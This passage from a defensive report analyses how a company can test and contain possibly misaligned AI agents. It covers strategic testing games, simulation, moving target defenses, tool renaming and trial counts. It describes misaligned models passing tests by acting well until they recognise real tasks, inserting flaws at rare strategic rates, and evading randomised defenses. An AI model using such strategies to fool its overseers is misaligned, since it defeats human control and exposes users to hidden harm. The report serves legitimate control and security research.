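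Chen and colleagues call the first effect screening and the second disciplining. A company that can tolerate occasional harm might rely on disciplining and accept a few failed tests. If R is 9, a misaligned model is willing to behave well up to 90% of the time to get the real task. With many tests, the company can set the pass mark just below 90%, and the model will meet it both in the tests and on the real task. But this requires a good estimate of R.

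It also requires the company to keep its word and reject a model that fails. If the company knows that even a misaligned model will behave well nearly 90% of the time, and considers that good enough, it has no reason to reject the model. The model can predict this and stop behaving well. Screening does not have this weakness, because a company that has seen a harmful act wants to reject the model.

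The company could instead let the model remember its tests but keep the number of tests random. If the company picks a number from 0 to 99 with equal odds, a misaligned model that places a modest value on harm does best by acting harmfully on its first task, which has a 99% chance of being a test. But when the number is 0, the company has to hand over the real task without any test, and a company that distrusts the model would be tempted to test it anyway. Chen and colleagues prove that tests do not help if the company cannot commit to its plan and the model has a full memory.

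These results assume that the model cares only about the real task, knows the rules of the game and plans consistently. They also assume that the company recognizes every harmful act in a test, which is difficult when flaws are well hidden. A final assumption, deliberately pessimistic, is that the model would rather get no task than behave well on one. Without that last assumption, the company can get the model to behave well every time.

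*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar game to a coding assistant that goes through 1,000 tests and then does 10,000 real tasks. The paper starts from a 50% chance that the model is misaligned. If a misaligned model mechanically inserted a flaw in 1% of its work, passing every test would cut the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. A misaligned model that chooses its rate strategically, and is indifferent between honest work and no work, would insert flaws only about once in 1,000 tasks. It would have a 37% chance of passing every test and would then insert about ten flaws in its real work.

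The result changes completely if the model can recognize real tasks, because it can then behave perfectly in every test, and adding tests doesn't help. The same is true if the model only sometimes finds clear proof that a task is real, but often enough to be worth waiting for. Chen and colleagues prove that screening still works in the long run when the clues are vaguer, as long as every clue that appears in real tasks also has some chance of appearing in each test.

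Randomizing the environment might help meet this condition. If server names and addresses change with every task, an unfamiliar name no longer suggests that a task is only a test. But the company would have to vary real and simulated tasks in the same way, and an agent could still detect other differences, such as whether a website outside the company responds normally. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues warn against relying on a result that is true in a theoretical model but may not be true in reality.

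### Predicting what the agent will do

A company that has a copy of the model can also run it in advance to predict its behavior. How useful this is depends on whether the agent has a source of randomness that the company cannot predict. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, distinguish between a simulation that reveals the agent's exact action and one that reveals only the odds of each action. In rock-paper-scissors, knowing the opponent's exact action lets a player win every time, but knowing only that the opponent chooses each option a third of the time gives no advantage.

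The two-configuration game works the same way. If the company could predict which attack the agent will prepare, it would run the other configuration and lose nothing. But if the agent chooses at random, preparing for A with probability 2/7, the company expects to lose 10 × 2/7 = 2.86 if it runs A and 4 × 5/7 = 2.86 if it runs B, so knowing the agent's odds does not reduce its loss. An agent that can run programs can usually get unpredictable random numbers from the operating system, so the company should not count on predicting individual choices.

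Learning the odds can still be valuable when the company has to decide how far to trust an agent. Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who can lend money to Bob's robot. If the robot repays her, she and Bob each gain 20. If it steals the money, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. If she refuses to lend, nobody gains anything. She can also pay 2 to simulate the robot before deciding.

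If the simulation reveals only the robot's odds of repaying, it does not help. Bob can build a robot that repays just often enough for Alice to break even, which means 100/120 of the time, or 83%. Alice would then never recover the cost of the simulation, so she has no reason to pay for it. Without a simulation, Bob would do best with a robot that always steals, so Alice would refuse to lend.

The result is better if Alice can also offer partial trust. Both sides then gain 10 if the robot repays her, and she loses only 25 if it steals. Bob's robot must now repay her at least 88% of the time, or Alice will switch from full to partial trust and Bob will earn less. At 88%, full trust gains Alice about 6 on average, which more than covers the cost of simulating. In equilibrium, Bob usually submits the robot that repays 88% of the time and occasionally one that always steals. Alice sometimes simulates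 and sometimes offers partial trust without simulating. Both end up better off than if she always refused.

The company could offer partial trust by issuing a release credential that works only on a limited group of customers. But the example works only if the robot cannot tell how much Alice trusts it. If it can see her choice before it acts, a simulation that reveals only the odds does not make both sides better off. An instance that can look up its own permissions could see how much the company trusts it, so the company would have to make the limited credential look the same as the full one.

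The example also assumes that Alice knows the payoffs and that Bob wants her trust enough to build a more reliable robot. A company might have this kind of relationship with the supplier of a model. With a misaligned model, the company could at best simulate behavior whose purpose it doesn't know, and the model might behave differently if it recognized the simulation.

Unpredictable randomness can also help the side being simulated. In another of Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues' examples, Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could predict his exact choices, she would know the password and take the money, so he would not do business with her. If she can learn only how he chooses, a randomly generated password keeps the account safe. For the same reason, an agent that has read the script that generates the release server's random name still can't predict the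 name.

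## Measuring the benefit and the cost to legitimate work

When the company picks a server name at random, an agent can't predict it, but legitimate scripts that still use the old name fail. The company can measure this disruption more easily than the benefit of the defense, because it sees 4,800 ordinary tasks a day and may never see an attack.

### Interruptions and delays

*Analysis of Concurrent Moving Target Defenses* (Connell, Pham and Philip, 2018) tested two defenses on one web server, measuring both their benefit and their effect on legitimate use. One switched at random among three web server programs, only one of which had the flaw that the attack needed. The other gave the machine a new network address. Both acted at random moments, so the attacker could not time them. A scripted attack took 28 seconds on average and failed if a change interrupted it. A second program imitated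 a legitimate user making short requests.

| Average time between program switches | Average time between address changes | Attacks that succeeded | Availability to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switches | No changes | 100% | 100% |
| 30 seconds | No changes | 15% | 98% |
| No switches | 30 seconds | 40% | 74% |
| 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 4.4% | 71% |
| 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 4.6% | 65% |

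Address changes were much more disruptive than program switches because each took 9.6 seconds rather than 0.6. If a change takes t seconds and the service runs for an average of μ seconds between changes, it is available for a fraction μ/(μ + t) of the time. With 30 seconds between address changes, this gives 30/39.6 = 76%, close to the measured 74%. The formula was less reliable when both defenses ran. In one combination, it predicted 91% availability but the user got 69%. Connell and colleagues concluded that the two defenses were not fully independent.

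The experiment makes the defenses look somewhat better than they are. Downtime stops attackers as well as users, so it accounts for part of the fall in successful attacks. The undefended server also always ran the flawed program. Choosing one of the three programs at random and never changing it would have cut the success rate to 33%, and permanently running either of the other two would have cut it to zero for this attack.

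Connell and colleagues also combined security and availability into one score, weighting availability three times as heavily as security, for a service that aims to be available 99% of the time. The best plan, switching programs every 30 seconds and never changing the address, scored 0.513. Switching every two minutes scored almost as well, at 0.509, and having no defense scored 0.394.

Replacing whole machines takes longer. *Design, Implementation and Experiments for Moving Target Defense Framework* (Ahmed, 2016) describes Mayflies, a system that regularly replaces virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). Ahmed tested it on a service with four copies that keeps working if one fails. Each replacement made one copy unavailable for 11 seconds, give or take 3.

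Without interruptions, the service handled 100,000 requests in 186 seconds. With four replacements it took 323 seconds, so each replacement added about 34 seconds, about three times as long as the lapse itself. Catching up probably caused much of the extra delay, because most new copies had missed about 6,000 requests. Sometimes the service crashed because Mayflies removed another copy before the newest one had caught up, and sometimes it got stuck in an endless loop while the copies tried to agree on a leader. Ahmed expects the slowdown to be negligible if replacements are at least five minutes apart.

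*Don't Wait to be Breached!* (2019) reports that building a new virtual machine took from two minutes on Amazon's cloud to ten on Microsoft's. A company can avoid most of this wait by preparing the new machine before removing the old one, as Ahmed did, but it must then pay for spare machines. The new machine also has the same flaws as the old one, so an intruder may be back within seconds.

If the example company's package service stopped for 11 seconds once a night, hardly anyone would notice. The same outage after every ten minutes of service would make it unavailable 1.8% of the time, and after every 30 seconds, 27% of the time. The effect on the agents could be larger than these percentages, because an instance that finds the service unavailable may start looking for a way around it.

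### Why organizations adopted so few of these defenses

Hamlet and Lamb, of Sandia National Laboratories, suspect that most organizations were put off moving target defenses because they inconvenience users and administrators. They argue that designers did not think enough about what depends on the things the defenses change, and that small laboratory experiments did not reveal the side effects. They suggest counting support requests and system crashes against a defense, along with money, memory and delay.

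Address space layout randomization, the main exception, fits their argument because most users never notice it. But they did not survey organizations about their reasons for rejecting other defenses. Ciocarlie and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise and the lack of a method for choosing what to vary, so inconvenience may be only part of the explanation.

Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers on agents and security in *A Survey on Agentic Security*. They found that moving target defense was the least explored category of agent defense, at 5.4%, and warned that it can be unreliable. They also found that stronger protection of any kind consistently takes more time and tokens, the units of text by which model providers usually charge.

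### Faults that are harder to trace

To investigate a task that failed at 14:10, an operator has to know what the random names in the log referred to at that time, so the company must record what each name referred to and when. It must also keep the randomization key for each task, or developers cannot rebuild the environment where the fault occurred. If every instance has its own names, one broken setting can produce 200 error messages that look unrelated. To prevent this, the company can keep a copy of the log that agents cannot read and add a permanent label to each entry in it.

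Accurate clocks matter more when changes are more frequent. Suppose one server's clock is five seconds slow. If names change every hour, the operator will look up the wrong meaning for about 0.1% of that server's log entries. If they change every ten seconds, half the lookups will be wrong. Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, simulated a network whose links changed on a schedule. In the simulation, a defender who blocked links by that schedule contained every attack when the defender's clock was exact and none when it was one step behind.

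Changes can also go wrong without anyone noticing. The cloud software that Ahmed used did not report whether each step of a replacement had worked. Starting the next step too early could crash the system, so Ahmed had to make the program check every second whether the previous step had finished.

Attackers can also use the records that help operators. In one experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI defender changed an administrator's password, but the attacker found the new one in the monitoring system's records.

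### How changed interfaces affect ordinary tasks

A tool's schema formally describes its interface, including the tool's name and the arguments it accepts. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 2,748 tasks, changing only the schemas. A translator converted each call back to the original operation, so every task remained possible. Success rates ranged from zero to 97%, depending on the model and the schema.

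Meaningless tool names did little harm to most models. An older small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 54% to 27%, but no other model lost more than 3 percentage points. Renaming tools therefore seems to do little harm for a company with recent models, but it also offers little protection.

Changes to the structure of the tools were more harmful. When Liu and colleagues merged all the tools for one kind of work into a single tool, with an extra argument to select the operation, the median loss was 19 points among the nine models whose weights are public. Each of these models lost between 19 and 73 points when the merged tool's arguments were nested. Splitting tools into smaller ones made little difference. Two commercial models were more robust, but even their success rates varied by 32 points between equivalent schemas, and they struggled most when choosing from a long list of tools.

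Liu and colleagues sorted these failures into seven types. In three of them, the agent took the wrong actions but finished without any error message. The company therefore can't rely on error counts to detect a bad schema and has to check the finished work.

Training helped models handle the kinds of change in the training data and new combinations of them, but not new kinds of change. A company that keeps inventing new ways to vary its interfaces would therefore have to keep retraining its agents. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that agents trained by imitating examples became more dependent on familiar names as training went on, while agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, kept their accuracy better.

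Tool names that help small models may be the worst ones for secrecy. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* recommends replacing tool names with ones that match what the model learned in pretraining, but any copy of the model can predict such names.

Tool descriptions seem to matter more than tool names. *AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how often one model, Hunyuan-3-High, succeeded before and after 67 changes to its tools. Replacing descriptions lowered success the most and also raised the cost of the tasks that the model completed. Adding a fake tool or removing a real one lowered success by only about five points. With just 25 tasks, a drop that small could easily be chance, but it is a reason to check whether decoys distract honest agents.

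Renaming can also break the software around an agent. *TabAgent* (2026) tested a program that uses records of past tool use to pick the tools an agent is likely to need. Renaming the tools barely changed the program's accuracy score when the records carried over to the new names, but when they did not, the score fell from 79% to between 36% and 55%. Removing half of the tools that a task did not need raised the score to 85%.

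These results favor hiding tools a task does not need over disguising the ones it does. The company should also try each new schema on a sample of its own tasks before using it, because Liu and colleagues could not reliably predict which schemas would be difficult without running some of the tasks.

### What evaluations leave out

Researchers who test moving target defenses often leave out the costs. Farhad and colleagues reviewed what 15 studies of network defenses had reported.

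| Measure | Studies that give figures | Studies that only discuss it | Studies that omit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Time needed to complete an attack | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Delay for users | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Amount of data the network can carry | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Service availability | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time to recover after a change | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Processor and memory use of the controller | 0 | 15 | 0 |

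Most of the studies used only one type of attack, and no two used the same test network, so their results are hard to compare. None of the measures shows whether users finished their work. A network can be available 99% of the time even if every task that depends on an old address fails.

Combining the measures into one score can also hide costs. Farhad and colleagues calculated a combined cost of 4.9% for their defense and used it for every interval between changes that they tested. Applied to their measurements, their formula gives 4.9% for changes every 30 seconds but about 23% for changes every 10 seconds.

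Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses*, offer a better model for a test. They tried two network defenses against an attack that spread from machine to machine and stole data. Their software built the networks, installed the defenses and collected the results automatically, which makes it practical to repeat the experiment many times. They measured how much each defense hindered the organization's work as well as how much it helped against the attack, and found that the two defenses differed on both measures.

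Hamlet and Lamb describe a related simulation framework by Zaffarano and colleagues. It measures whether users get their work done and whether data arrives intact and unexposed, then averages the results. Evaluators should also keep the separate figures, since a defense that protects all data but stops half the work could have the same average as one that does moderately well at both.

Experiments by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues in April 2026 show what can happen when nobody measures legitimate work. An AI attacker had an hour to collect markers hidden on two practice networks. The researchers ran it first without a defender, then with AI defenders in different places.

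| Where the defenders worked | Markers captured, 6-machine network | Markers captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| No defender | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| On one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| On every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| On a central machine that controls the others | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

On the larger network, the defenders got the zeros by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable. The outage counted as a perfect defense because there were no legitimate users whose work it could disrupt.

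The paper's headline claim that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55% is also selective. It leaves out the defenders on single machines, which hardly helped on the larger network, and the smaller model that locked itself out. The defenders mostly tightened security settings instead of randomizing anything, but the basic design of testing the same attacker on the same network with and without the defense is worth copying.

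### A test for the example company

The company can place harmless markers where it would least like an agent to go, such as a fake customer record or a practice release server, and tell test instances to reach them. This measures what the agents are able to do, not how often they would try. It should test each version of the defense under these conditions:

1. **A static baseline.** The company runs the attack and a set of ordinary tasks in the current environment. It then repeats both in an environment with random names that never change. The second baseline separates the effect of unfamiliar names from the effect of changing them.
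2. **An uninformed attacker.** The test instance knows its goal but nothing about the defense.
3. **An informed attacker.** The instance also knows how the defense works, including the range of possible names and the re-randomization interval, but not the key.
4. **An adaptive attacker.** The instance can keep notes, try again and change its method. The testers also improve its instructions after each round, as a developer with a grudge might.
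5. **Many instances at once.** All the instances pursue the same goal and can use whatever services they would normally share.

The company should decide whether to adopt the defense based on the results against informed and adaptive attackers, because it can't expect the design to stay secret from agents that work inside it. A defense that stops only uninformed attackers may still be useful, but it could stop working as soon as one instance finds the documentation.

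In every condition, honest instances should be doing ordinary tasks during the attacks. If attacks and honest tasks both fail, the defense has caused an outage. The testers should also record why each attack failed, because an outdated address and a lost connection have different implications for the company.

*ToolRobustBench* (2026) renames tools but keeps a record of their real names, so testers can see whether an agent picked the wrong tool or used the right one incorrectly.

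Testers should measure more than a single attempt, reporting the chance of success after 1, 10 and 100 tries and how long those tries take. They should also include several targets. When Connell and colleagues protected machines with program switches and address changes every 30 seconds, the attacker had a 4.4% chance of breaking into a single machine and a 15% chance of breaking into at least one of six.

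Finally, the testers have to check how the agents succeeded. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacker seemed to capture 19 of 27 markers, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of those captures.

### How many trials the test needs

Suppose attacks succeed 4% of the time against one defense and 8% of the time against another. In 50 trials of each, two attacks would succeed on average against the first and four against the second. But with so few trials, the worse defense would do at least as well as the better one about a quarter of the time by chance. The better defense would also have a 13% chance of stopping all 50 attacks and looking perfect.

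A standard formula gives the number of trials needed for each defense:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when the two defenses are equally good. For 4% and 8%, the result is

7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0736) / 0.0016 = 550 trials of each defense, or 1,100 in all.

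Connell and colleagues came close to this number, with 500 trials of each setting. When they switched programs every 30 seconds, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time (±1.8 points) if addresses also changed every 30 seconds, and 8.6% of the time (±2.5 points) if addresses changed every two minutes. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the experiment was just big enough to separate the two settings.

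Larger differences need far fewer trials. To tell a 50% success rate from 35%, the company needs about 170 trials of each.

The trials have to be independent. If 200 instances share a message board, one discovery can help them all, so the whole group counts as one trial. Testing each defense on 550 such groups would take 110,000 instance-hours, or 23 days of the company's entire capacity. Using groups of 20 would take a tenth of that, but might miss behavior that appears only in larger groups.

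Small losses of legitimate work also take many trials to detect. If agents normally complete 90% of their tasks, the company needs about 15,000 tasks with the defense and 15,000 without it to detect a fall to 89%. It can get these from ordinary work in about six days by applying the defense to half its instances. Running each task both with and without the defense would usually require fewer tasks.

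### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are assumed except the 4,800 tasks a day. Suppose agents attempt something seriously harmful 12 times a year, half the attempts succeed, and each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is then $600,000 a year. Suppose also that each failed ordinary task costs $5. The company does about 1.75 million tasks a year, so each extra percentage point of failures costs $87,600 a year.

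The company has enough staff time for one of four projects. The second column gives the assumed share of successful attacks that each project would prevent.

| Project | Attacks prevented | Loss avoided | Extra task failures | Cost of failures | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize all names, addresses and tools every night | 30% | $180,000 | 1 point | $87,600 | $92,400 |
| Randomize only what ordinary tasks do not use, and add decoys | 20% | $120,000 | 0.1 points | $8,760 | $111,240 |
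| Isolate the instances from one another | 40% | $240,000 | 0.2 points | $17,520 | $222,480 |
| Narrow each instance's permissions | 70% | $420,000 | 0.5 points | $43,800 | $376,200 |

Narrower permissions come first here because the company assumed they would prevent the most attacks. This is plausible, since they also stop an agent that looks up the current address and uses it immediately, but the company should replace its assumed percentages with results from its own tests.

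Whether randomizing everything is worthwhile depends heavily on how many extra failures it causes in ordinary work. It breaks even if it raises the failure rate by about 2 points. At 5 points, the company would lose $258,000 a year. It also pays for itself only if there are at least six attempted attacks a year, whereas narrower permissions need only two.

Randomization is worth less once the company has narrowed its permissions. The remaining expected loss is $180,000. If randomizing everything prevents 30% of that, it saves $54,000 but costs $87,600, so it is no longer worthwhile. Randomizing only what ordinary tasks do not use saves $36,000 and costs $8,760, so it is still worthwhile. Both savings may be overestimated, because narrower permissions and a hidden release server stop many of the same attacks.

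The result is different if a single attack could be disastrous. If each successful attack cost $10 million instead of $100,000, randomizing everything would save $5.4 million a year even after the company had narrowed its permissions, which would easily outweigh losing 1 point of ordinary work. The company would still do better to narrow permissions first, but it would then have good reason to add the other projects too.
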